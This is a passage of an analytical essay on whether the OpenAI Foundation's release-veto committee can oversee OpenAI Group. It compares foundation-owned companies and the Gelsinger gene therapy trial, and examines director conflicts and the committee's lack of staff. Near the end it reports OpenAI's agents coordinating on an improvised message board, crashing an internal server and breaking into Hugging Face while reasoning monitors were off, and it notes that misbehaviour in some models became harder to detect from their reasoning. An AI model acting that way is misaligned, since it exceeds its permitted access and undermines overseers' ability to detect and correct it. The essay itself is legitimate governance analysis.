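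Some of the jump would probably have happened at any company put up for sale, because buyers usually pay extra for control. Hansmann and Thomsen also point out that this was one event at one company. Over the four years around it, Hershey's shares did much better than its industry and the Dow Jones index. Both findings could be right, because a company can do well under a trust and still be worth more to a buyer.

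The trustees decided to sell, then changed their minds under what Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* describes as intense legal and community pressure. They don't look like owners who resisted pressure. If the Trust turned out to be a patient owner, it was because a state official stopped the sale.

The same article condemns the Attorney General's argument that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, since Hershey meant his wealth to go first to the school's orphans. The Attorneys General who oversee the OpenAI Foundation could more easily argue that outsiders matter, because its mission names all of humanity. The Hershey case also shows that they might use their power to oppose diversification, even though selling shares would reduce the Foundation's conflict of interest. They would have weaker grounds than Pennsylvania's Attorney General had, because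 the Foundation could sell its ordinary shares without giving up control.

The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, did sell the drug company it once owned, Wellcome. By the 1980s and 1990s, Eldar and Ørberg explain, the trust was struggling to reconcile the company's need to reinvest with its own need for money to give away. It sold its last shares in 1995 and now funds itself from a diversified portfolio. Giving up control suited the trust because it had no further reason to oversee the company.

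American evidence is scarce because of the 1969 tax law that forced the Kirby Foundation to sell. Before then, charitable foundations that controlled companies were common. Congress worried that they were delaying their giving, that running businesses distracted their managers, and that donors were using them to keep control of companies. The law imposes a tax of up to 200% on a private foundation that holds more than 20% of a business and doesn't sell the excess in time.

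American limits on foundation ownership of businesses do not apply to a few companies. The law treats Hershey's trust as a different kind of charity, and a later exception covers foundations that own all of a business and receive all its net operating income, as with the food company Newman's Own. In 2018, Hansmann and Thomsen knew of no empirical work on an American company of this kind other than the Hershey study. That study cannot show how a typical American foundation would behave.

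### Novo Nordisk's board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation's position is much more like the OpenAI Foundation's. It holds just over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's shares through its investment company but has more than 70% of the votes, because some of its shares carry ten votes each. The foundation's rules require it to keep control of the company.

In October 2025 the Foundation fell out with Novo Nordisk's board over the board's membership. The company's shares had slumped, its chief executive had left, and his successor, Mike Doustdar, was trying to revive sales of Wegovy. The board said it had proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity (Novo Nordisk, 2025), but the Foundation wanted a more extensive change.

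The Foundation won, and the chair, the vice chair and five other directors stepped down on November 14. Lars Rebien Sørensen became the company's chair. He already chaired the Foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016, so Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup* listed him as not independent.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed its candidates in order to support Doustdar's plans and regain growth, according to AllMind AI's summary of the announcement. Sørensen would stay only two or three years, while the company found a long-term successor and brought in new directors.

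The Foundation may have acted out of impatience. It removed directors within months of a fall in the share price, although the company's profit had risen by 21% in 2024. The outgoing board, rather than the Foundation, asked for the continuity that a patient owner is supposed to provide.

The Foundation's intervention could also be stewardship. An investor who disliked the board could have sold its shares, but the Foundation has to keep control and live with the results. If it thought the directors were letting rivals take the market for weight-loss drugs, waiting would have been negligent. The limit on Sørensen's term also suggests that the Foundation wanted to fix the company's problems rather than raise earnings quickly. The new board's research spending over several years would be better evidence of the Foundation's motives than the speed of the board change.

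Stewardship seems the likelier explanation, but it gives little reassurance about safety vetoes. The Foundation acted decisively because the business was in trouble. If the OpenAI Foundation oversaw its company in the same way, it would quickly notice a delay that let Google or Anthropic take the company's customers.

The case does show that a foundation with a minority of the shares can overrule a company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has the same legal power, but its directors would find it harder to use, because most of them also sit on the company's board and would have to overrule their own decisions.

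### Patience about profit and caution about harm

Novo Nordisk's success with Wegovy began with the Foundation's refusal to give up control in the 1990s and 2000s, when the company was losing ground in diabetes drugs and considered merging with several rivals. The company kept working on the type of drug that led to Wegovy, while others, including Roche and Eli Lilly, dropped similar projects because of severe side effects such as anaphylactic shock.

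Eldar and Ørberg present this as an example of patient ownership, and it is a good one. An owner in a hurry might have sold the company or stopped paying for the research. But the Foundation's patience allowed Novo Nordisk to pursue a kind of product that competitors had abandoned over safety problems. That doesn't make Novo Nordisk reckless, since its drugs were different and regulators, rather than the Foundation, decided whether they were safe enough to sell.

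Patience makes it easier for an owner to use a veto, but the owner also needs a reason to use it. An owner who plans fifty years ahead could still ignore a danger that would fall mainly on strangers.

The studies closest to this question use environmental and social ratings. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) compared listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industries between 2003 and 2020. The foundation-owned companies had higher ratings, kept up their environmental and social work during the financial crisis, and committed to larger emission cuts after the Paris climate agreement. Cutting emissions costs a company money and mostly benefits outsiders, so this is some evidence that foundation owners consider other people's interests.

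The evidence is weaker than it first looks. An earlier draft by Schroeder and Thomsen, with the same title, found that foundation-owned companies rated higher than family firms, but found only that they rated no worse than investor-owned ones. The main result therefore seems to depend on which companies researchers choose and how they compare them. Several foundations that own companies also helped fund this work. Committing to cut emissions is also easier than deciding to withhold the company's most important product.

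Lenders seem to trust foundation-owned companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024) reports that banks give them better loan terms than they give companies controlled by families or institutional investors. But a bank is concerned with being repaid, and has no reason to reward a borrower for protecting people outside the company.

Counts of product recalls, accidents or injuries would be much more useful here. Neither Thomsen and colleagues nor Hansmann and Thomsen collected them. Schroeder and Thomsen mention an argument by the economists Bénabou and Tirole that responsible companies have fewer accidents, but measure responsibility with ratings. Drug companies would make a good test, because they have many kinds of owner and regulators record their recalls. Researchers would still have to allow for the possibility that a careful company recalls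 more products because it looks harder for faults.

### What these scholars think of OpenAI

Eldar and Ørberg divide companies controlled by nonprofits into two types. One exists to earn money for the nonprofit's charitable work, as Novo Nordisk does. The other pursues a social purpose through its own business, and the nonprofit's job is to hold it to that purpose. They place OpenAI before its 2025 restructuring in the second type. The restructuring, they say, appears to have moved it towards the first, partly because the nonprofit now has a large stake that can fund grants.

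This describes the financial arrangement well but leaves out the release veto and the mission-only rule, which belong to the second type. OpenAI now looks like a mixture of the two, which Eldar and Ørberg allow for. The mixture is a problem because the two types need different owners. A foundation that depends on its company for income should usually want more profit, as the other investors do, while one meant to restrain its company needs to be willing to act against those investors' wishes.

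Eldar and Ørberg worry mostly about those other investors. Like Weiss, they think a company's need for outside money can defeat formal control, and they attribute Altman's return in 2023 to pressure from Microsoft. They want nonprofit boards to be independent of anyone with a financial interest in the company, and they want public authorities to check that companies keep to their social missions. They admit that responsible AI development is too vague to certify easily.

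Eldar and Ørberg also note that a nonprofit doesn't need any right to a company's profits in order to police it. In one of their examples, the British fair-trade coffee seller Cafédirect, a nonprofit holds a single special share that lets it veto changes to the company's ethical commitments. In another, Triodos Bank, a Dutch foundation controls the votes while individual investors hold the economic interest.

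The clothing company Patagonia has gone further by using two bodies. A trust holds the voting shares and keeps the company to its environmental purpose, while a separate nonprofit receives the profits and spends them on conservation. Patagonia did this for tax reasons, but the same split would suit OpenAI. One charity could keep the Class N shares and the release veto. Another could own the ordinary shares and the warrant, and make the grants. The people deciding whether to release a model would then have no endowment to protect, and the money would still go to medical research.

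## When hospitals and universities owned shares in what they reviewed

Universities that test new medicines have also had to decide whether the same institution should hold shares in a company and judge the safety of its product. McKinney and Korn (2005) explain in *Should an Institution That Has Commercial Rights in a New Drug* that a 1980 law, the Bayh–Dole Act, encouraged American universities to license their inventions to companies. Some universities took shares in those companies. Their ethics boards, formally called institutional review boards, also had to decide whether trials of the inventions were safe enough to go ahead. Most members of these boards work for the institution.

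### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a mild form of a genetic disease that stops the liver from clearing ammonia properly. He mostly controlled it with diet and medication. In September 1999 he took part in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). The researchers infused his liver with an adenovirus, a common kind of virus, altered to carry a working copy of the gene he needed. The trial was meant to find a safe dose, and his father said he was doing it for other people. He was the last of 18 participants and received the highest dose. His immune system reacted violently to the virus, and he died four days after the infusion.

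Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* gives the fullest account of who stood to gain. James Wilson, who ran Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, had helped found Genovo, a company with the rights to market his discoveries. He and his immediate family owned 30% of it, and Penn owned 3.2%. Genovo also gave the institute more than $4 million a year, about a fifth of its funding, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Traber out, U. seeking successor* (2000). When another company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, Wilson was due to receive stock worth about $13.5 million and Penn about $1.4 million. The stock later plummeted, so both may have ended up with much less.

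Penn's shares in Genovo were worth about as much as Genovo paid the institute every four months. Losing them would have made little difference to a large university, whereas losing its OpenAI shares would matter to the OpenAI Foundation. The lead researcher personally held the largest stake in Genovo, which makes the case less comparable to that of OpenAI's committee.

Penn had examined Wilson's conflict years before the trial began. In December 1994 its technology transfer office, which sells the university's inventions, asked a standing committee on conflicts of interest to review his role in Genovo. Members wondered how he could make unbiased decisions about research in which he had a financial interest. The draft minutes of one meeting, but not the final version, include a question about how Wilson and Penn could avoid liability if a patient died.

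The committee let him keep his shares but made them nonvoting, and barred him from Genovo's scientific advisory board. Penn also made him give up the share of equity and royalties he would otherwise have received as the inventor. These terms limited his control over Genovo but left him with a large financial stake in the trial's success.

### What the reviewers knew

The ethics boards of Penn and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a federal advisory committee on gene research all approved the trial. The committee voted 12 to 1 in favour, with four abstentions, after some members questioned whether it was wise to enrol patients with only mild disease.

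The reviewers relied on the researchers to follow the approved plan and report what happened. According to the FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002), which set out the agency's case for barring Wilson from testing experimental drugs, the researchers often did neither:

- The plan required them to halt the trial if a single patient had a serious (Grade III) reaction. At least two patients had serious liver reactions, and the trial continued.
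- They enrolled patients who should have been ineligible. One had ammonia levels of 114 and 91 micromoles in the days before treatment, when the limit was 70.
- They had agreed that a man could only be the third patient at any dose, because men with the disease may be more fragile. They then treated a man second at the highest dose, which matches Gelsinger's place in the trial.
- They didn't update the consent form after monkeys given a higher dose developed a life-threatening clotting disorder.
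- In August 1999, a month before Gelsinger's death, their annual report to Penn's ethics board said that no serious adverse effects had occurred. The FDA counted six patients with serious reactions since the previous report.

Wilson disputed many of the allegations but acknowledged that the consent form should have mentioned the monkeys' illness. He also told the FDA that later reports had given the ethics board correct information about earlier patients. The FDA answered that the board had relied on the misleading version for a year while deciding whether higher doses were safe.

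The Office for Human Research Protections (2001), a federal agency, found that Penn's ethics boards often lacked the information they needed to approve research properly and had repeatedly failed to review studies at least once a year. An outside panel appointed by Penn's president thought the boards might have too much work. According to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Report of Independent Panel* (2000), they handled three to four thousand studies a year, with about 80 adverse events for every hundred studies, which works out to between 2,400 and 3,200 adverse events a year.

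An ethics board in that position could miss a dangerous trial even if the university owned no shares. The panel also criticised Penn for having bioethicists report to a researcher whose decisions they were helping to make.

### Whether the shares caused the failures

Steinbrook concludes that no evidence links Penn's or James Wilson's financial interests to Jesse Gelsinger's death, and James Wilson has denied that money influenced any clinical decision. Robin Fretwell Wilson, a legal scholar who studied internal Penn documents from the family's lawsuit, argues in *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* (2010) that proof of such a link will probably never exist unless a researcher confesses. She adds that the trial might have gone the same way even if Penn had made James Wilson sell his shares.

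Some of the evidence suggests that the shares were not to blame. The consent form disclosed financial interests for Penn, Wilson and Genovo, but none for the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, whose ethics board also approved the trial. Late reporting also extended well beyond Penn. After Gelsinger's death, federal agencies reminded gene therapy researchers of their duty to report serious adverse events, and researchers soon submitted nearly 700 reports, some about earlier deaths. Many of those researchers may have owned shares too, however, so the late reports do not rule out shares as a cause.

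Still, most of the failures at Penn made it easier to keep the trial going, as one would expect if the researchers badly wanted it to succeed. Gelsinger's father at first defended the doctors, then changed his mind at a federal meeting that December. In *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*, he wrote that the financial conflicts led to "a blindness" to the danger, but insisted that these were not bad men. This fits the experiments in which people who had taken a side sincerely misjudged the facts. But scientists who owned no shares could be blind in the same way if they hoped to cure a disease or to be the first to do so.

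The family sued Penn and the researchers in September 2000 and reached a confidential settlement within two months. *Legal liabilities in research* notes that a trial might have decided when an undisclosed financial conflict makes an institution liable, and whether people in authority who know of one must step in. The consent form did disclose that Penn and Wilson had an interest in the clinical trial's success, but in a single sentence that gave no amounts.

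In 2005 the federal government settled its own claims that the institutions and researchers had made false statements about the study. Penn paid $517,496, and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where one of the lead doctors worked, paid $514,622, according to *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (University of Pennsylvania Almanac, 2005). Both denied wrongdoing. Robin Fretwell Wilson writes in *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania* that nobody ever examined the substance of the FDA's original charges in detail.

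An institutional conflict may also weaken oversight long before anyone votes on a trial, by leaving the review office understaffed. Penn controlled the size of the office that staffed its ethics boards, which had five full-time employees in fiscal year 1998 and 23 by 2005. There is no evidence that Penn kept the office small to protect its investments, but a university that hopes to profit from its research has little financial reason to pay for people who slow it down. The same worry applies to the OpenAI Foundation's apparent lack of oversight staff.

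### How ethics boards handled their conflicts

Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues surveyed 893 members of ethics boards at 100 academic institutions and published the results in 2006. In the previous year, 36% of members had at least one financial relationship with a company, such as consulting or owning stock. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research* reports that members had told their board about only two-thirds of these relationships. Nearly a third of those who reported a conflict over a particular study had taken part in reviewing it anyway.

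The Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials* reports that more than 85% of members thought their colleagues' ties didn't influence decisions. They could be right, because a member with ties to a drug company may know more about its drugs and judge them more accurately. But people are poor judges of bias. Campbell told Imaging Technology News that finding out whether the ties affected anything would take a different kind of study, one that worked backward from trials with problems.

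Board chairs may not know when a member with a conflict of interest votes. In a later survey described by the Harvard Gazette (2009), all the chairs who had recently dealt with a conflict said that no conflicted member had ever voted on the study concerned. The chairs' and members' answers covered different periods, so both could be accurate, but it is more likely that some members voted without the chair realising they had a conflict.

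Campbell and colleagues repeated the members' survey in 2014 and received 493 replies from research-intensive medical schools and teaching hospitals. About a third of members still had industry ties. The share who thought a colleague had failed to disclose a relationship properly fell from 10.8% to 6.7%, according to The Rheumatologist, which also reports that many doctors still voted on studies in which they had a conflict. 2 Minute Medicine notes that fewer members felt pressure from their institution to approve studies, but cautions that members may have under-reported their own improper votes.

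In the 2014 survey, 14% of board members said they had seen bias against industry in the presentation of studies to the board, and 8% said they had seen bias in favour of it, MDedge reports. A board that recruits people to look for danger may well end up with some who dislike companies.

These surveys mostly cover members with personal ties to industry. A member whose employer would profit is a closer parallel to OpenAI's committee. Klitzman (2011), in *Members of the Same Club*, interviewed 46 leaders, administrators and members of ethics boards for about two hours each. He found conflicts that seemed non-financial but came from a possible gain or loss to the member's colleagues or institution. Members often decided for themselves whether to withdraw. Forty-six interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that people on these boards notice their employer's interests.

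Recusal helps little when the whole institution has the conflict. An ethics board can decide without a member who consults for a drug company, but if the university owns shares in that company, every member who works there has the same conflict. OpenAI's committee has this problem too, because all its members sit on the board of the Foundation that owns the stake.

### The medical standard

Penn's outside panel advised in 2000 that shares held by a researcher or the university "may be ill advised", even where they had no practical effect. Penn's new policy for researchers, which took effect in 2003, barred anyone running a clinical trial from owning shares in a private company that sponsored the trial. For a public company, the limit was $10,000 or 5% of the shares. These limits applied until a year after the trial, although Penn could grant exceptions in "compelling circumstances".

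The leading medical bodies adopted similar rules. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, recommended that people with a significant financial interest in the outcome of a study on humans should generally not conduct it. *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger* explains that this rule covers anyone with substantial responsibility for designing, running or reporting the study. The year before, the Association of American Medical Colleges and the Association of American Universities had issued joint guidance asking institutions to define carefully when circumstances were compelling enough for an exception, considering the science, the type of financial interest and how much the research could affect its value.

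The universities' guidance applies the same presumption to the institution itself. A hospital or university with a significant stake in a product should presume that the human trial belongs elsewhere, unless there is a compelling reason to run it in-house, such as when only the inventors can safely carry out a new operation. Even then, outsiders should help to oversee the trial. McKinney, writing in 2005, was more permissive and thought universities should be free to test products in which they had commercial rights, provided that an external board approved the trial.

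Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued in 2000 that the only solution was to eliminate financial conflicts as far as possible, so that patients need not wonder about a researcher's motives. Critics replied that a strict ban would delay vital research. Robin Fretwell Wilson prefers close monitoring throughout a trial when the financial stake is large. She thinks monitoring at Penn would presumably have caught that the monkeys' deaths, disclosed in an earlier version of the consent form, had been removed.

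Her proposal suits OpenAI better than a ban does. Testers paid by the Foundation could check whether the company had kept its promises to the committee about safeguards. At Penn, the researchers followed different precautions from the ones the ethics board had approved, and even a board with no conflict of interest wouldn't have known.

Medical schools were slow to apply the rules to themselves. In 2001 and 2002 the two associations urged them to adopt policies on institutional conflicts as well as individual ones, according to Inside Higher Ed. In 2006 Susan Ehringhaus, Campbell and others asked all 125 accredited US medical schools whether they had done so, and published the answers in 2008. KFF Health News' *38% of U.S. Medical Schools Have Policies To Prevent Conflicts of Interest* reports that of the 86 schools that replied, 38% had a policy on the institution's own financial interests,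 37% were planning one and 25% had none. If none of the other schools had a policy, the share among all 125 was 26%.

Schools were more willing to regulate their staff. At least two-thirds had policies on their officials' financial interests, according to Medical Xpress' *Gaps exist for adopting conflicts of interest policies among medical schools* (2008). The survey came before the guidance of 2008 and 2009, so more schools may have adopted policies since. A school with a policy can still accept trials, because an institution that wants to keep a promising study can often find circumstances it considers compelling. The strength of the presumption depends on the people who decide on exceptions, and they usually work for the institution too.

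### Why the medical rule doesn't transfer easily

If Penn had decided its stake in Genovo was too large, it could have asked another hospital to run the trial. Patients would have waited a little longer, and a different ethics board would have reviewed the risks. OpenAI can't send a model to another company's safety committee in the same way, because the release veto belongs by contract to a committee of the Foundation. An outside panel could advise the committee, or the Foundation could agree not to approve a release without the panel's consent, but someone would first have to create the panel and give it access to unreleased models.

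The Foundation can argue strongly that its committee is indispensable under the medical criteria for an exception, but it has a very weak case that its stake is harmless, and it could sell the stake while keeping the committee.

Patients can also refuse to join a trial, a protection that people who could suffer from the misuse of an AI model don't have. Gelsinger might have refused if he had been better informed about the monkeys and the earlier patients.

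We can't tell from one death how often such conflicts do harm. More than 4,000 patients had taken part in gene transfer studies by February 2000, and Gelsinger's was the first death that doctors directly attributed to the treatment. Reporters and regulators examined Penn's finances because he had died. To estimate the effect of the shares, researchers would need to compare injuries and broken safety rules at institutions that owned a stake with those at similar institutions that didn't, including trials where no one had looked into who owned shares.

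## Pressures on OpenAI's directors that do not come from the endowment

Penn's ethics boards may have failed because of overwork and poor information rather than the university's shares. OpenAI's committee could also approve models too readily for reasons unrelated to the Foundation's wealth. If so, selling the Foundation's shares wouldn't help much.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By the following Wednesday he had been reinstated. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) reported that two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were leaving the board. The nonprofit's stake was then reportedly about 2%, so its directors had a much smaller endowment to protect than they have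 now.

The board had acted partly because it didn't trust the information it was getting. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, McCauley testified that directors had little confidence that the information reaching them was good enough for informed decisions, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer when the board acted, said in video testimony that Altman did not always tell the truth (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, cites a Wall Street Journal report that executives had collected dozens of examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty, including a false statement that the legal department had approved a release without safety testing.

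Altman's dismissal put in doubt a planned tender offer in which investors were to buy billions of dollars of shares from employees. Piedmont Exedra, a California news site, reports that directors also heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". McCauley testified that the board reversed its decision after staff sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to bring him back. The employees may have been protecting their share sales, but many may have preferred Altman to a board that wouldn't explain the dismissal.

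Microsoft had its own reasons to want the crisis to end. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the court that the company had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. It couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it had diverted computing power from its own AI teams. When the board dismissed Altman, Nadella feared that OpenAI's staff would leave in large numbers. He tried to hire Altman and Brockman, partly to keep them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, Courthouse News reports.

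Nadella's offer made the board's position much worse. If most of the staff had followed Altman to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly anyone left. A director who cared only about the mission, not the nonprofit's wealth, could have given in for that reason.

Microsoft had less success in choosing the new board. Its executives discussed candidates with Altman by text message, and its chief technology officer responded to the suggestion of Diane Greene, the former Google Cloud chief, with a "strong, strong no" (GeekWire). But Nadella testified that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people and that OpenAI initially chose none of Microsoft's preferred candidates (The American Bazaar). He also acknowledged that Microsoft had no formal authority.

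Obsolete reports that other investors began demanding an end to the nonprofit structure after the dismissal. They applied pressure through the terms of their investments. OpenAI would have had to return $20 billion of the $40 billion it raised in early 2025 if it didn't restructure by the end of that year. An earlier $6.6 billion investment had a similar condition, with a deadline of October 2026 and 10% interest. These terms threatened the company's ability to pay for computing power, which would have worried its directors whether the nonprofit owned 2% or 26% of the company.

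The events of 2023 are good evidence that a board can lose to commercial pressure even without much of an endowment. They are weaker evidence about the release veto, because a three-month delay threatens employees much less than losing a popular chief executive, and the committee could show them test results to justify the delay. Some employees would probably support it. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

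The nonprofit also had some financial interest in 2023, because it had a claim on any profits above the investors' caps. And its board dismissed Altman before backing down. A board with hundreds of billions of dollars in shares might never have dismissed him, so the episode doesn't rule out an effect from the endowment today.

### Directors with two loyalties

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, if nobody has left since September 2026. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the Not For Private Gain letters, argued in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that this overlap badly weakens the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors. If OpenAI Group released a model that the committee had blocked, the Foundation's strongest response would be to remove the company's board, but nine of the eleven people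 voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

The overlap could also affect the committee's own votes. A dual director might approve a revenue forecast for the company and later judge the safety of the model that the forecast depends on. The mission-only rule would forbid them to consider the forecast when judging safety, but they would still know about it and might feel responsible for meeting it. They could feel this pressure even if the Foundation had all its money in government bonds.

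Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write the Not For Private Gain statements, took a more mixed view in the podcast episode *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (80,000 Hours, 2025). He noted that parent organisations and their subsidiaries often share directors. This can reduce friction because the people who set the nonprofit's goals can also make sure that the company follows them. If managers object to a safety decision, a director on both boards can answer that they are acting for the nonprofit and have the authority to insist.

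Whitmer thought this would take courage and integrity, and would be hard even for serious, capable people. He would have preferred about two shared directors, with the rest independent, which is close to the arrangement Hansmann and Thomsen found worked best in Denmark. Todor Markov, another former employee, was somewhat less worried by the overlap. He pointed out that the Foundation's directors have a legal duty to the mission, which the Attorneys General can enforce.

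Dual directors also bring information, since they see the company's plans and hear its managers argue about them. But the committee doesn't need dual directors for this, because Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings as observers. The advantage of a dual director over an observer is a vote on the company's board, which they could use to get more money for safety testing, for example. The committee could keep that advantage with one or two dual members instead of three.

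OpenAI Group's other stockholders have some power over directors who sit on both boards, because with enough votes they can remove a director from the company's board. They can't remove anyone from the Foundation's board, so a director who angered investors by blocking a model could lose the company seat and still serve on the committee. Kolter and Christiano don't face this pressure because they aren't on the company's board.

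Stockholders can also sue the company's directors on its behalf. While OpenAI is private, Whitmer explained, those suing need about 2% of its shares, which would be worth $25 billion at the November 2026 valuation. After a stock market listing, the threshold would fall to 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is lower, so far more people could threaten dual directors with a lawsuit. The threat of a lawsuit should mostly encourage caution in release decisions, because the mission-only rule strengthens claims that directors neglected safety and weakens complaints about lost profits.

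### Directors whose companies do business with OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed the heads of two financial companies, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both its boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected the appointments with a possible listing in 2027. Both companies are also OpenAI customers, large enough for OpenAI to feature them on its website. Of the ten directors on the Foundation's board before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

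| Director | Commercial tie | Known to be on the committee? |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy | No |
| Bret Taylor | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer | Yes |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres | No |
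| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer | No |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer | No |

Unlike the Foundation's stake, these interests are personal. If Quora does better because OpenAI releases a good model, D'Angelo may become richer. Medical schools have regulated personal conflicts of interest more readily than institutional ones.

A customer may not always want a quick release. Sierra's chatbots might improve with a new model, but BNY is a bank, and criminals could use a model that excels at hacking to attack banks. D'Angelo's history suggests that customers can defy OpenAI. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast, noted that people had wondered whether D'Angelo would be afraid to antagonise OpenAI because of his business. D'Angelo voted to remove Altman in 2023 anyway, and Poe survived. He also remained on the board, so at least one member of today's committee has seen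 what happens when directors act without the staff's support.

OpenAI's definition of an independent director has changed. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, told Obsolete that in 2019 OpenAI asked only whether a director owned equity in the company. She said that financial interests in an organisation's partners, such as its customers and suppliers, also count under the law.

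The 2025 agreements with the Attorneys General require most of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director can't be an employee or manager and must have no relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment", but the company's board decides whether a relationship is that serious.

The result depends almost entirely on how the board applies this test. All six directors in the table sit on the company's board, which apparently has nine members. If only Altman is disqualified, because of his job, the other eight are independent. If the ties in the table also disqualify directors, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman are independent. Not For Private Gain therefore describes OpenAI as potentially noncompliant with the requirement. The directors also judge one another's independence, and most of them would have reason to want a lenient standard.

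Whitmer thinks the Attorneys General expected OpenAI to handle such ties as companies usually do, by having directors disclose their interests and step aside when necessary. Taylor has publicly promised to recuse himself from decisions where he has a conflict. In November 2025, Whitmer and Wiblin didn't know whether any director had stepped aside from the vote on the restructuring, which could have greatly affected some directors' businesses.

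Outside interests explain decisions by the full boards better than decisions by the committee. Of the directors with such interests, only D'Angelo is known to sit on the committee. Two of its other members are among the three company directors for whom Not For Private Gain lists no ties. The other directors could still influence the committee by choosing its members or deciding how much staff it gets.

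### Part-time members and missing staff

The committee's members serve part-time, and several have demanding jobs elsewhere. In November 2025, when the committee had four members, Whitmer said it would be "a big failure mode" if they had to oversee OpenAI without staff. He wanted the nonprofit to hire a manager for the committee's work. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain still knew of no oversight staff at the Foundation.

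The Support and Services Agreement covers the staff and resources that OpenAI Group owes the Foundation. OpenAI hasn't published it or said how much help the committee gets. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI for specific numbers, so that outsiders could see whether support was growing. The right to resources also won't help much if five busy people don't know what to ask for. Any employees the company lent to the committee would probably expect to return to their old managers, so they might be reluctant to embarrass them.

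A committee short of time might approve every model, but it can also delay one by asking for more data, as Kolter testified that it has done. The greater danger is that members don't know there is a problem to ask about.

The months before the Hugging Face break-in show how this could happen. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been communicating on an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI's systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests.

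After the break-in, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only once Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. During that week, even honest managers couldn't have warned the committee. OpenAI has not said whether the committee heard about the earlier incidents. If it didn't, a committee overseeing the company for a charity with no shares wouldn't have heard about them either.

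The committee also depends on teams that keep changing. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, the month before. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The head of safety systems had announced his departure in July. In 2025, Obsolete reported that the leader of the team focused on catastrophic risks had stepped down, less than nine months after OpenAI reassigned the previous leader. A spokesperson said then that OpenAI had consolidated safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company employees. Such frequent changes must make it harder for part-time directors to know whom to ask and whose assessments to trust.

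Christiano's arrival should help the committee question technical claims, but it doesn't give the members any more time. He also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members and OpenAI's leaders were taking the risks. He had only just joined, but his comment is some evidence that the members aren't indifferent to safety.

Outside testers could give the committee information that doesn't pass through managers. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Altman had promised them "employee level" access, but researchers complained that the programme fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The programme's value to the committee depends on whether assessors can report their findings directly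 to the committee, including those the company would rather keep quiet.

### Whether bad news reaches the committee

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. On October 8 they published a letter to the committee and two other oversight groups. They wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts.

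All three had worked on matters that the committee would need to understand. Korbak had helped investigate why misbehaviour in Astra-class models had become harder to detect from their written reasoning. He was also the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

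OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

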